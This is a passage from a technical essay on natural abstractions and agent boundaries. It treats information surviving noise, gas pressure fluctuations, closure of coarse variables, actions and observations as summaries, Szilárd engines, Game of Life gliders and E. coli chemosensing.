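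The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to determine which summary is sufficient at a particular distance. Suppose each relay flips a bit with probability one in a million. After 1,000 relays, about 0.99 bits of information remain, so a summary used at that distance should include the bit. After ten million relays, almost no information remains. The theorem establishes only that the limit is zero, which would also be true if the information vanished after three relays.

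Most summaries that people use are of this temporary kind. Jenner and colleagues note that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy, where noise has erased all trace of it. Soares makes the sharper criticism that the theorem covers only the infinite case, and that its conclusion isn't the limit of anything sensible that one can currently prove about finite cases. Wentworth has since replied that he underestimated how hard it is to extend his results to finite approximations. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he also suggested that a different theorem might be a better foundation for his programme.

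The theorem also doesn't show that the surviving summary is small. If every clerk copied the message perfectly, fₜ(Xₜ) would have to contain all of it, and the theorem would still hold. The claim that distant summaries have few dimensions is about our universe and needs separate evidence, as Jenner and colleagues point out.

Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, contain some evidence that a few summary variables can be enough. One example lists the strengths of the patterns of covariance between distant sets of variables. The first four are 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001, so the first pattern is about 5,000 times as strong as the second. This evidence is limited because covariance only detects linear relationships and its size depends on the units. The case for stars is stronger, because the law of gravity limits how much the summary can leave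 out.

The surviving summary also depends on which surfaces one draws. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, podcast host Daniel Filan imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agrees that surfaces drawn outwards along one beam can give a different summary from those drawn along the other. He adds that the theorem is about what happens in the limit, not about distance as such.

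### The pressure of a gas

For a gas pressing on a wall, we can calculate how good a summary is at a finite scale. The microscopic exchange is a series of molecular impacts, and the summary is the pressure P, the momentum the gas delivers per unit area per unit time.

If molecules of mass m leave the wall as fast on average as they arrive, each impact delivers an average momentum of √(2πmkT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing the pressure by this gives the number of impacts per unit of area and time:

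P / √(2πmkT)

A nitrogen molecule has a mass of 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, so at 300 K its average impact on a surface delivers about 3.5 × 10⁻²³ kg m/s of momentum. A pressure of one atmosphere (101,325 pascals) therefore corresponds to about 2.9 × 10²⁷ impacts per square metre per second.

If the impacts are independent, a patch that expects N of them will typically receive about √N more or fewer. The relative fluctuation is therefore 1/√N:

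| Area | Time | Expected impacts | Relative fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 1 millisecond | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 μm² | 1 microsecond | 2.9 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 nm² | 1 nanosecond | 29 | 19% |
| 10 nm² | 1 second | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

Impacts also differ in strength, which raises these fluctuations by up to about 13%. The independence assumption works well for the smallest patch, but molecules near a large patch collide with each other many times in a millisecond, so the figure for a square centimetre is only a rough estimate.

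Pressure summarizes molecular impacts well for a door, but poorly for a patch the size of a protein over a nanosecond. The failure is visible under a microscope in Brownian motion, where a tiny grain in still water jitters because the impacts on opposite sides don't balance at every moment. The average pressure is the same on every side, so a description in terms of pressure alone would predict that the grain stays still.

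The averaging time matters as much as the area. Over a second, even the patch of ten square nanometres receives enough impacts to keep its average pressure steady to within six parts in a million. But averaging for too long can remove a signal. Ordinary conversation changes the air pressure by about 0.02 pascals, or two parts in ten million. An ear can detect this change because it is thousands of times larger than the random fluctuation on a square centimetre over a millisecond. A gauge that averages over a minute removes it along with the noise. A summary is therefore good only at a given scale, and whether that scale depends on the observer is a separate question.

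Pressure is also sufficient only for mechanical effects. Carbon monoxide has almost exactly the same molecular mass as nitrogen. Replacing one nitrogen molecule in a thousand with carbon monoxide changes neither the pressure nor the rate of impacts, but it makes the air dangerous to breathe.

### Closure in a moving fluid

Sufficiency concerns what we can learn from a summary about another system. If the exchange continues over time, we also need to know how the summary will change. The summary would save little work if we needed the microstate for each update.

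Let Zₜ = f(Xₜ) be the values of a set of summary variables at time t. The set is closed if

P(Zₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) = P(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ)

so that its present values predict its next values as well as the full microstate would.

Fluid flow is the standard example. We can divide the air in a pipe into cells 1 cm long and record the density and momentum of the air in each. For simplicity, we keep the temperature fixed; otherwise, we would need to record energy too. Suppose the density is 1.2 kg/m³ everywhere, and air enters one cell at 1 m/s and leaves it at 0.9 m/s. After 10 microseconds, the density in the cell has risen by 0.01%, which raises its pressure by about 10 pascals. Over the next 10 microseconds, this extra pressure speeds up the air at the border with the next cell by about 8 mm/s. We can continue in this way without tracking individual molecules.

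Density alone is not closed, meaning that its current values do not determine its later values. Two pipes, each sealed at one end, can have the same density in every cell while the air moves towards the sealed end in the first pipe and away from it in the second. A moment later, the density at the sealed end will have risen in the first pipe and fallen in the second.

Density and momentum work as summary variables because mass and momentum are conserved. The mass in a cell can change only when air crosses the cell's borders, and its momentum can change only through this flow and through forces at the borders and walls. Sound takes about 30 microseconds to cross a 1 cm cell, and each molecule collides about 200,000 times in that time, so almost everything else about the molecules becomes random long before the cell's density or momentum has changed much.

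Closure is still only approximate for a fluid, and it fails for a few very unusual microstates. Friction slows the air in a pipe and turns its motion into heat. If someone could exactly reverse the velocity of every molecule, including those in the walls, the heat would turn back into motion and the flow would speed up. No equation in terms of density and momentum predicts this. Fluid equations work because molecules are almost never in such a state.

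We can make this precise by requiring closure only for typical arrangements of the molecules. *Pitman-Rogers on Finite State Markov Chains* describes such a condition, called intertwining, which compares two procedures that start from the same probabilities for the coarse variables. The first fills in the microscopic details according to a fixed rule and then runs the microscopic system for one step. The second runs the coarse model for one step and then fills in the details by the same rule. The two models are intertwined if both procedures give the same probabilities for the microstate.

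Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study closure in general and compare it to the way software runs on hardware. When a computer executes the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. To test whether a set of coarse variables is self-contained in this sense, they group together microscopic histories that give the same probabilities for the future of the coarse variables. They then do the same with histories of the coarse variables alone. If the microscopic histories allow better predictions, the coarse variables are not self-contained.

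Because Rosas and colleagues use whole histories, their test is easier to pass than the definition above. In the closed pipe, two density readings a moment apart show how much air has entered or left each cell, and therefore how the air is moving. A record of past densities can make up for the missing momentum, even though the present densities can't. Rosas and colleagues also distinguish prediction from control, and call a coarse level causally closed when interventions on its variables are enough to guarantee particular outcomes for other variables at the same level. Causal closure is useful in practice because it is much easier to heat a glass of water than to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in it.

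Screening off and closure are different conditions, and a summary can meet either one without the other. A star's mass and position determine its gravitational pull on a distant star at this moment, so they screen off the rest of its microstate from that pull. They are not closed, because the first star's next position also depends on its momentum. The total mass of air in a sealed room is closed, since it never changes. But it doesn't screen off the rest of the air's microstate from the reading of a barometer in the room, because that reading also depends on the temperature.

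Fourteen numbers can summarize two stars in a wide orbit around each other, seven for each star (one for mass, three for position and three for velocity). Each star's numbers determine its pull on the other, and all 14 are enough to calculate their own later values. If the stars orbit so closely that they raise tides on each other, their shapes and spins also affect the orbit, and the 14 numbers are no longer enough for either purpose.

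## Reading the two summaries as actions and observations

Two distant stars affect each other only through a few numbers that summarise each star. Wentworth proposes that the same holds for an agent and its environment. The numbers that summarise the agent are then its actions, and the numbers that summarise the environment are the agent's observations.

### From a laptop to an agent

Wentworth introduces the construction with a laptop, so that he doesn't have to say first what makes something an agent. The laptop runs a two-line program that sets x to 12 and prints 5x + 3, and the number 63 appears on the screen. The construction takes four steps:

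1. Choose a system. Here it is the laptop, with microstate A.
2. Choose what counts as far from it, such as the user and the rest of the building, with microstate E. "Far" means that many noisy variables lie in between, whatever the distance in metres. A technician with a probe on the processor is near the laptop in this sense, even if the probe's display is in another room.
3. Average over the noisy variables in between, such as air molecules and stray light. If N stands for all of them, P(A, E) = Σ P(A, N, E), where the sum runs over every value of N. The result no longer mentions N, but it keeps any influence that passed through N.
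4. Find a summary of each side that is sufficient for the other: P(E | A) = P(E | f(A)) and P(A | E) = P(A | g(E)).

The two equations in step 4 imply that the microstates A and E share exactly as much information as f(A) and g(E) do. Wentworth calls f(A) the laptop's output and g(E) its input. The processor has billions of transistors, whose voltages differ from run to run, but only the two digits on the screen reach the user. This program has no input, but if the user had to enter x, the input would be the number they meant to type.

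For the laptop, leakage includes the sound of the fan, because someone who hears it speed up learns that the machine is under heavy load. Wentworth describes the job of compiler writers and chip designers as making the output match the source code on any input, with as little leakage as possible.

If the programmer's specification fixes the output in advance as "63", the fan's noise is leakage. If the output is defined as everything about the laptop that affects things far away, the noise is part of the output and nothing leaks, but the list of outputs gets longer. Under this wider definition, the heat that ruins the prizes in Soares's box is part of the agent's action, even though no policy in Hutter's sense outputs it.

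The same reasoning applies to systems other than computers. When a person sits in a room, their body heat and anything they say or do reach the far side of the building, but almost none of the detail in their exchange of molecules and photons with the air does. Similarly, the weather outside affects their skin mostly through the temperature and pressure of the air. The same steps also work for a rock, which affects distant things through its mass and temperature. The construction therefore picks out actions and observations for a system we already regard as an agent, but it doesn't show that the system is one.

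### Work and heat in a cylinder of air

Suppose an agent controls a piston that encloses one litre of air at one atmosphere and 300 K. Its action is the position of the piston, and its observations are the pressure and temperature of the air. It slowly pushes the piston in until the volume has halved. The result depends on the walls:

| Walls | Final pressure | Final temperature | Work done on the air | Heat that leaves the air |
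|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct heat | 2.0 atm | 300 K | 70 J | 70 J |
| Insulated | 2.6 atm | 396 K | 81 J | 0 J |

When the walls conduct heat, the temperature stays constant, and so does pressure times volume. When the walls are insulated, pressure × volume^1.4 stays constant for air, so halving the volume multiplies the pressure by 2^1.4, or about 2.64.

The piston's position and the initial pressure are the same in both rows, so they can't predict the final pressure on their own. If someone halved the volume with the walls insulated and then removed the insulation, the pressure would fall from 2.6 atmospheres to 2.0 while the piston stayed still. A model with only position and pressure can't explain that fall. Adding the air's temperature, T, explains it, because at half the original volume the pressure in atmospheres is always 2 × T/300. To predict the fall in advance, the model also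 needs the temperature of the room and the rate at which the walls conduct heat.

Physicists divide the energy that crosses the boundary into work and heat. Work is energy transferred through a change in a coordinate the description tracks, here the position of the piston. It equals the force on the piston times the distance the piston moves, added up over the stroke. Heat is energy transferred through motion the description doesn't track, such as the vibration of the atoms in the walls.

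Work and heat look much alike at the scale of molecules. If a molecule flying at 500 m/s meets a piston advancing at 1 m/s, it bounces off at 502 m/s. Every molecule that hits the piston head-on gains energy this way, and these gains add up to the work. A molecule that hits a steel wall at 300 K meets an iron atom vibrating at about 200 m/s, sometimes towards the molecule and sometimes away from it, so a collision may add energy to the molecule or remove it. On average, energy flows from the hotter side to the colder one, but the wall as a whole does not move, so the force on it does no work.

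Someone who tracked the position of every atom in the wall could record each of these transfers as a force times a distance, so all the energy would count as work and none as heat. The choice of summary variables changes how the energy is divided into work and heat, but not the total change in the energy of the air, which is zero with conducting walls and 81 joules with insulated ones.

The example is also symmetrical. The agent affects the air through the piston's position, and the air affects the agent through pressure and temperature. We could equally call pressure the air's "action" and position its "observation". We call the other side the agent because we set up the example so that it chooses where to put the piston.

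### Being uncertain of one's own observations

In this construction, an observation is a property of the environment, and Wentworth says it is perhaps better thought of as an output of the environment than as an input to the agent. The data that reach the agent can misrepresent the observation, as the robot's battery gauge could, because they pass through the noisy variables in between.

Suppose an agent in the warm-or-cold room watches one of the thermometers, which is right nine times in ten, and switches on a fan whenever the thermometer displays "warm". The agent's behaviour depends on the state of the room, so that state is its observation, and the display is its incoming data. When the display shows "warm", the agent should be only 90% confident that the room is warm, which means it is uncertain of its own observation.

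Standard accounts of learning don't allow for this. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, they assume that an agent is perfectly sensitive to some aspect of the world, meaning that it updates on a piece of evidence if the evidence is true and never if it is false. The thermometer fails to meet this condition one time in ten.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, developed a theory of learning without certainties. Suppose the heating is on with probability 0.8 if the room is warm and 0.1 if it is cold. Jeffrey's rule weights the two cases by the agent's new confidence in each:

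P(heating on) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

The rule is valid only if the display leaves the figures 0.8 and 0.1 unchanged. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, a summary of Jeffrey's views, calls this condition "rigidity" and notes that he didn't think it always holds. In the example, it holds if the display provides no further evidence about the heating once the state of the room is known. It fails if the thermometer hangs directly above the radiator, because a "warm" display is then evidence about the radiator as well as the room.

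An agent that treats the display as certain evidence, and reasons from there to the room and the heating, also gets 0.73, so one can reach this result without adopting Wentworth's definition. A defender of certain evidence can always move the certainty from the thermometer to the signal the agent received. This is a good reply for a digital computer, whose error correction makes the received bits extremely reliable. It is weaker for a brain, because the retina sharpens contrasts before sending the signal on, the optic nerve adds noise, and the visual cortex processes the result again. This makes it hard to say at which stage the signal has been received.

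Wentworth grants that one could define inputs as incoming data, but he objects that nothing in the high-level model corresponds to such data, since it contains only the two summaries. The objection seems strongest when the instrument changes. If someone replaces a mercury thermometer with a digital one, the incoming data change from the height of a column to a row of digits, but the agent still observes whether the room is warm. The ordinary definition is still more convenient for an engineer who has to specify which bits enter a machine.

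### The eye, the optic nerve and the car

If a high-level model leaves out the raw incoming data, exactly where those data enter the agent shouldn't matter much to the model. Wentworth suggests that his own boundary could begin at the eye, the photoreceptors or the optic nerve. The raw data differ greatly between these places, since an eye has around 100 million photoreceptors but only about a million nerve fibres leading out of it. But when a driver approaches a traffic light, all three carry nearly the same information about the light. A model that puts the boundary at any of them will include the observation "the light is red" and give about the same probability that the driver brakes.

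The models aren't quite identical. Someone who presses gently on the side of a closed eye sees a spot of light. If the boundary is at the front of the eye, the spot is a disturbance inside the agent. If the boundary is at the optic nerve, the retina is part of the environment, and the spot correctly indicates that the retina is active. Jiang's results are also compatible with Wentworth's claim, because the summary of a distant traffic light can stay the same even when moving the boundary changes the values of states.

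Outputs differ from inputs because actions do appear in the high-level model. On this side, Wentworth draws the boundary around what the agent treats as under its control when it plans. This criterion is sharper than any available for incoming data, but it still leaves some freedom, and he says he can count his car as part of himself while he is driving it. A driver who plans to move into the left lane treats the car's position as something to choose, much as a pedestrian treats the position of their feet. If the car starts to skid on ice, the driver can no longer choose its position and has to plan in terms of the steering wheel and the brake, so the boundary moves back to the driver's hands and feet within a second or so.

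The philosopher Andy Clark reaches a similar view from the study of the mind. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, he argues that biological agents have boundaries, but that these are neither unique nor stationary.

The planning criterion can conflict with the definition of an action as the summary of the agent on which the environment depends. The noise of the car's engine may wake people along the road, so it belongs to that summary, but it plays no part in the driver's plans. Conversely, a driver whose steering has just failed may still plan a lane change that turning the wheel can no longer produce. In ordinary cases the two criteria overlap enough for Wentworth to use both. When they differ, the environment responds to the agent's physical influence, which does not match what the agent thinks it is choosing.

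### Port maps

Wentworth starts from noise and looks for the variables that survive it. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, starts from the variables. Let Xₜ be the state of the agent at time t and Eₜ the state of the environment. Two functions, which he calls port maps, extract a few interface variables from each. Π_X(Xₜ) plays the role of an action and Π_E(Eₜ) the role of an observation. Fagan then assumes that each side affects the other only through its port:

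P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Eₜ) = P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Π_E(Eₜ))

P(Eₜ₊₁ | Eₜ, Xₜ) = P(Eₜ₊₁ | Eₜ, Π_X(Xₜ))

This makes explicit how the exchange proceeds over time, which the laptop example leaves vague. But the equations are assumptions, and a physical system may violate them. Suppose the port between the agent and the cylinder consists of the piston's position in one direction and pressure and temperature in the other. If the agent rests a warm hand on the cylinder and heats the air from 300 K to 303 K, the pressure rises by 1% while the piston stays where it is. The air has responded to the hand's temperature, which isn't in Π_X, so the second equation is false.

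Fagan also assumes that the microscopic world is deterministic, and he attributes the randomness in the agent's behaviour to details of the environment that the ports leave out. These two ideas are only partly compatible. If the microscopic laws are deterministic and the first equation holds exactly, Xₜ and the value of the port determine Xₜ₊₁. Hidden details can still make later port values hard to predict, so the agent's behaviour will look random to anyone who doesn't see the port. But if those details add noise within a single step, they influence the agent by a route other than the port, which is leakage as defined here. It is safer to read the equations as approximations that are good when the unlisted influences are small.

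Fagan gives three criteria for choosing the interface variables. The environment should influence the agent only through these variables. They should preserve the distinctions that the agent needs for prediction and control. They should also include nothing superfluous, because an agent that tracks irrelevant fluctuations must eventually erase the record, which takes energy. The minimum energy for erasing one bit at temperature T is kT ln 2, a limit known as Landauer's principle. At 300 K it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so erasing a billion useless bits every second takes at least about 3 × 10⁻¹² watts, which is negligible beside the 20 watts or so that a laptop draws. The third criterion matters more under Fagan's own measure of efficiency, which divides goal-directed work by the amount of information irreversibly processed, so every useless bit lowers the agent's efficiency however little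 energy it uses.

That measure needs a goal, which Fagan assumes is specified from outside. Two people who assign different goals to the same machine could therefore identify different ports for it. Wentworth's construction avoids this problem on the observation side, where noise determines which information survives, but it requires noise to be present.

### Direct contact and fine sensors

The list of observations can be short even without noise. The tapes between Hutter's two Turing machines are noiseless, but the list is short because the tapes are the only connection and each carries one symbol at a time. A construction based on summaries gives the right answer in this case without any averaging.

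Problems arise when the contact is both noiseless and wide. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, study agents that are part of a deterministic world governed by local rules. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is black or white and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. They prove that if an agent's input is all the cells on its boundary, the standard picture holds exactly, with the agent as a policy that interacts with a partly hidden environment.

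The input is large, though. For an agent that occupies a square of 100 × 100 cells, the number of outside cells that can affect it grows with the time over which we want to predict it:

| Steps to predict | Outside cells that can matter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 404 |
| 10 | 4,400 |
| 100 | 80,000 |

After 100 steps, the list is eight times as long as a complete description of the agent. Nothing between the agent and its surroundings removes detail, so one changed cell at the right distance may alter what happens inside. The rule does discard a little, though. Neighbours affect a cell only through whether two, three or some other number of them are black, which reduces 256 possible patterns to three classes. But neighbouring cells share neighbours, so the reduction is much smaller for a whole square.

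Where there is noise, a good enough sensor can undo it. Suppose a laptop draws one microamp more when a certain secret bit is 1 than when it is 0, and the current fluctuates randomly by about 100 microamps. A single measurement tells almost nothing about the bit. But if the laptop repeats the same computation many times, the fluctuations average out:

| Measurements averaged | Remaining noise | Chance of guessing the bit correctly |
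|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microamps | 50.2% |
| 10,000 | 1 microamp | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 microamps | over 99.9999% |

Cryptographers call a route like this a side channel, and attackers use power measurements to recover encryption keys. Wentworth allows for such sensors by adjusting what counts as far away. The secret bit is part of the laptop's output for the person with the meter, but not for someone who only reads the screen. This keeps the construction consistent, but it makes the list of actions depend on which instruments exist in the environment, including those that nobody has switched on yet.

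A fine enough sensor can even change what counts as heat. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilárd imagined a box that contains a single gas particle at temperature T. Someone slides a divider into the middle, finds out which half the particle is in, and lets the divider move towards the empty half. *Optimal work extraction and mutual information in a generalized Szilárd engine* (2019) describes how the particle's collisions then push the divider, which can lift a weight. The work comes to kT ln 2, the same as Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. The energy flows in as heat from the surroundings, and one bit about the particle's location is enough to turn it into work.

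The second law of thermodynamics still holds. The engine needs a physical memory, because the movement of the divider has to stay correlated with where the particle started. *The physical observer in a Szilard engine with uncertainty* (2023) explains that over a full cycle, running this memory uses at least as much work as the engine gains. So an agent with a very fine sensor can use details that a pressure gauge averages away, but doing so requires work.

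Extra precision also stops helping when the missing information is of another kind. *Partially Observable Szilárd Engines* (2021) inserts the divider at an angle, so the particle's horizontal position does not always determine which side of the divider it is on. *Thermodynamically rational decision making under uncertainty* (2023) uses a version that is easier to calculate. Its divider runs down from the top of the box, horizontally through the middle, then down to the bottom. If the horizontal part takes up a third of the box's width, the particle's horizontal position determines its side in the left and right thirds. In the middle third, the particle is equally likely to be above or below the divider.

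An agent that reads only the horizontal position can extract work in two cycles out of three, for an average of two thirds of kT ln 2 per cycle. A sensor that measures this position to a millionth of the box's width does no better than one that reports only "left", "middle" or "right". The agent's behaviour depends on which third the particle is in, so that is its observation in Wentworth's terms. The agent can be completely certain of this observation here, but when the particle is in the middle third, the agent still doesn't know which way to let the divider move.

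## When a summary is a well-defined observation or action

In the Szilárd engine with the bent divider, all positions within the same third of the box count as one observation. More generally, states of the environment that have the same effect on the agent count as one observation, and states of the agent that have the same effect on the environment count as one action.

### Grouping states by their effects

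Let Aₜ be the agent's microstate at time t and Eₜ the environment's. Two environment states e and e′ are the same observation if

P(Aₜ₊₁ | Aₜ = a, Eₜ = e) = P(Aₜ₊₁ | Aₜ = a, Eₜ = e′) for every agent state a.

Two agent states a and a′ are the same action if

P(Eₜ₊₁ | Aₜ = a, Eₜ = e) = P(Eₜ₊₁ | Aₜ = a′, Eₜ = e) for every environment state e.

The words "for every" matter because a sleeping passenger reacts the same way to a red light and a green one, but a driver doesn't. The two lights are therefore different observations for anyone who is sometimes asleep and sometimes driving.

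Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, use both definitions and state a theorem about them. We can add an observation variable, through which all influence on the agent must pass, and an action variable, through which all influence on the environment must pass, without changing the probabilities of anything that can happen to the agent and the environment. The groups therefore capture the whole influence in each direction. Like the smallest sufficient summary, they are also as coarse as possible.

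The test is causal because its probabilities describe what would happen if someone put the agent and the environment into those states. In the room with two thermometers, the agent switches on a fan whenever the first thermometer displays "warm". An onlooker who sees only the second thermometer can predict the fan's state correctly 82% of the time. But changing the second display by hand does not affect the fan, so two states that differ only in that display are the same observation.

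The test's result also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose the first thermometer takes a fresh reading every second, with independent errors. With a step of a hundredth of a second, the agent responds only to what the display shows now, so the two observations are the incoming data, "display warm" and "display cold". With a step of a minute, the fan will be on with probability 0.9 if the room is warm and 0.1 if it is cold, whatever the display shows now, so the two observations are "room warm" and "room cold". A longer step thus has the same effect as the noisy variables in Wentworth's construction.

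### The surroundings of a glider

*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) carries out the full test for observations on a very simple system. A glider is a small pattern in the Game of Life that moves diagonally across the grid. It alternates between two forms, a wedge and a rocket, and repeats every four steps, shifted one cell horizontally and one vertically. Beer counts the white cells next to the black ones as part of the glider, because the pattern falls apart if they are the wrong colour.

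The glider then has 24 cells immediately around it, which can be black or white in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways. Beer tried all of them on both forms. The vast majority, 16,683,428, destroy the glider whichever form it has. The other 93,788 are survivable for at least one form, and they have only six different effects:

| Form of the glider | What happens to it | Number of surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | It carries on as if alone | 8,320 |
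| Wedge | It keeps its heading but skips a step of its cycle | 21,112 |
| Wedge | It reverses, starting from one of the two rockets in the cycle | 8,192 |
| Wedge | It reverses, starting from the other rocket | 34,816 |
| Rocket | It carries on as if alone | 15,456 |
| Rocket | It turns through a right angle | 7,040 |

The rules of the grid explain why so many surroundings have the same effect. For the 8,192 surroundings in the third row, 11 of the 24 cells can be either colour, because none of them touches a cell of the resulting glider. Seven must each have one particular colour. The remaining six can form only 4 of their 64 possible patterns, so there are 2¹¹ × 4 = 8,192 surroundings in total.

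Beer describes these six classes as all that a glider can distinguish, but he defines them separately for the two forms. The causal test puts two surroundings in the same class only if they have the same effect from every agent state, so it gives a slightly different count. Both forms stay undisturbed in 1,148 surroundings, including the empty one. Another 7,172 leave a wedge undisturbed but destroy a rocket, and 14,308 do the reverse. Relative to the glider's orientation, the surroundings fall into seven survivable groups and an eighth that destroys both forms.

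The count also depends on what we include in the glider's state, which the test does not specify. Beer points out that a glider cannot internally determine its orientation or whether it is left- or right-handed. If we leave these out, only the states "wedge" and "rocket" remain, and his six classes become four.

A well-defined observation may be of little use for predicting the next one. Beer follows three surroundings from the class in the third row, each in an otherwise empty grid. The glider survives for one step in the first, three steps in the second and indefinitely in the third. Of the 72,440 surroundings that a wedge survives for one step, it survives only 4,458 for two steps and 2,241 for more than ten. In the earlier terms, the observations are not closed, because the next one depends on details of the surroundings that do not yet affect the glider.

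Finding a glider's actions requires working out how it affects its surroundings. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derive the map of these effects from the glider's structure, without trying every case. They add that a glider's possible lives also depend on how the environment responds to it. Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, works out both the glider's effects and the environment's responses in full, though only for small enough grids.

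In an otherwise empty grid, two gliders that meet can destroy each other or pass without any effect, but neither can make the other turn. This is because every effect in the table except "carries on as if alone" requires black cells in at least two separate places around a glider, and a second glider touches it in only one.

### What a bacterium senses

*E. coli*, a gut bacterium about two micrometres long, is a less clear case. It swims towards food by alternating straight runs with tumbles that point it in a random new direction. If the concentration of food rises during a run, the cell tends to run for longer. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current concentration with that of the recent past.

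The cell's incoming data are the molecules that drift into receptors on its surface. In 1977, Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated how accurately an ideal cell could measure a concentration by counting these molecules. As with molecular impacts on a wall, the relative error of a count of N arrivals is about 1/√N. Faster diffusion, a larger cell and a longer counting time all increase N and so reduce the error.

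The numbers in Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, show how hard the task is. If the food is the amino acid aspartate at one micromolar, about 120,000 molecules reach the cell's sensor every second, so a one-second count varies by about 350, or 0.3%. If the concentration increases by a factor of e (about 2.7) every centimetre, a cell swimming up the gradient at 12 micrometres per second encounters a rise of only 0.12% in a second. After about a second, the cell is likely to have changed direction.

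Berg and Purcell argued that bacteria come close to the limit set by counting, and many physicists accepted this. For example, Bialek and Setayeshgar's *Physical limits to biochemical signaling* describes chemotaxis, the steering of a cell by chemicals, as limited directly by counting noise. Mattingly and colleagues object that Berg and Purcell's 1977 calculation shows what accuracy is possible, not that any bacterium achieves it.

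They therefore measured how much information the cell retains. They held single bacteria in place, changed the concentration around them in small steps, and used fluorescent proteins to track the activity of the enzyme that controls tumbling. In shallow gradients, this activity carries only about 1% of the information that an ideal counter would get from the arriving molecules. The rest is lost to slow random fluctuations inside the cell. In steeper gradients the share rises to about 10%, but only because the extra steepness adds little to the ideal counter's information. A typical cell gets about 0.01 bits per second in a gradient a centimetre long, so it takes more than a minute and a half to collect one bit.

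The finding appeared in *Nature Physics* in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*. Endres's commentary, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), calls the work compelling but notes that it relies mainly on information theory and should be tested further with detailed simulations of the cell's chemistry. It also reports that a simulated cell using all the arriving information climbed the gradient only a few times faster than a real one, so the missing 99% may be of little use to a bacterium.

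The signal that matters to the cell is the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration changes:

s = d(log c)/dt = g × v

Here g is the steepness of the gradient and v is the cell's speed up it. s isn't a property of the environment alone, because two cells at the same spot with opposite headings have opposite values of s. The causal test compares environments from every agent state, including every heading. Over steps long enough for individual arrivals not to matter, it therefore gives the local concentration and its gradient as the observation. s then follows from that observation and the cell's motion. s is a good enough summary for steering, but it depends on both the environment and the cell, so it doesn't belong to either side of the boundary.

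### Ambiguous actions

A summary of the agent can also fail to be a well-defined action. Suppose someone describes a rower's action as pulling on the oars with a total force of 100 newtons. The boat goes straight ahead if the rower pulls equally on both oars, but turns right if the whole force is on the left oar. The total force isn't a well-defined action because it groups together states of the rower that have different effects.

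Philosophers of science know this as the problem of ambiguous manipulations, from Spirtes and Scheines (2004), *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Their example is total cholesterol, which for simplicity is the sum of two components, LDL and HDL. Doctors long regarded LDL as harmful to the heart and HDL as protective. With invented numbers, suppose that each extra unit of LDL adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's risk of heart disease and each extra unit of HDL removes 0.2. The person's risk is now 10%, and we raise their total cholesterol by 20 units:

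| How the total rises by 20 | New risk |
|---|---|
| All LDL | 12% |
| Half LDL, half HDL | 9% |
| All HDL | 6% |

The question "What happens if total cholesterol rises by 20?" has no single answer. (Trials of drugs that raise HDL have mostly been disappointing, so HDL's real effect may be much weaker, but the example works as long as the two components have different effects.) Spirtes and Scheines point out that an experimenter may not know that a variable has components like these. They work out when one can still reliably predict the effects of a manipulation without assuming in advance that the manipulation is unambiguous.

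Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, avoid the problem by building the summary from the effects. In their setting, an image I may cause a behaviour T. They put two images i and i′ in the same group if

P(T | do(I = i)) = P(T | do(I = i′))

where "do" means that someone sets the image instead of waiting for it to occur. They call the result the causal partition, and each group is one value of a new, coarser variable. Such a variable can't be ambiguous about T, because any two ways of setting it to a given value have the same effect on T.

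For the invented cholesterol numbers, the causal partition groups people by LDL − 2 × HDL. Raising LDL by 20 and HDL by 10 leaves this quantity unchanged, and the risk stays at 10%. This new variable works only for the effect we used to construct it. If the two components affected the risk of stroke in the ratio 1 to 1, the variable's effect on that risk would be ambiguous. A summary that worked for both diseases would have to record both components. Likewise, the rower's total force is a good action if we only want to know how fast the boat accelerates forwards.

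Images can fall into different groups when someone sets them than when someone only observes them. In one of their examples, a horizontal bar in the image makes the behaviour more likely. A vertical bar has no such effect, but it normally appears only alongside a hidden factor that also makes the behaviour more likely. Someone who only watches will find four groups of images, since both bars help to predict the behaviour, while someone who draws the bars will find two, since only the horizontal bar changes it.

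Chalupka and his colleagues prove that, except in rare coincidences, each causal group of images consists of one or more whole groups found by passive observation. An experimenter can therefore use passive data to sort the images into groups, then test one image from each group instead of every image.

### Actions as alternative continuations

Both tests so far assume that the agent has a state of its own that can vary. Biehl and Polani also ask what an action could be in a world whose rules determine everything that happens, or at least its probability, since nothing in such a world can make something happen beyond what the rules produce.

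They start from a list of patterns that count as entities, such as all the complete histories of gliders on a grid. An entity acts at time t if some other entity in another possible history

1. occupies the same cells at time t,
2. has exactly the same environment at time t, and
3. is different at time t + 1.

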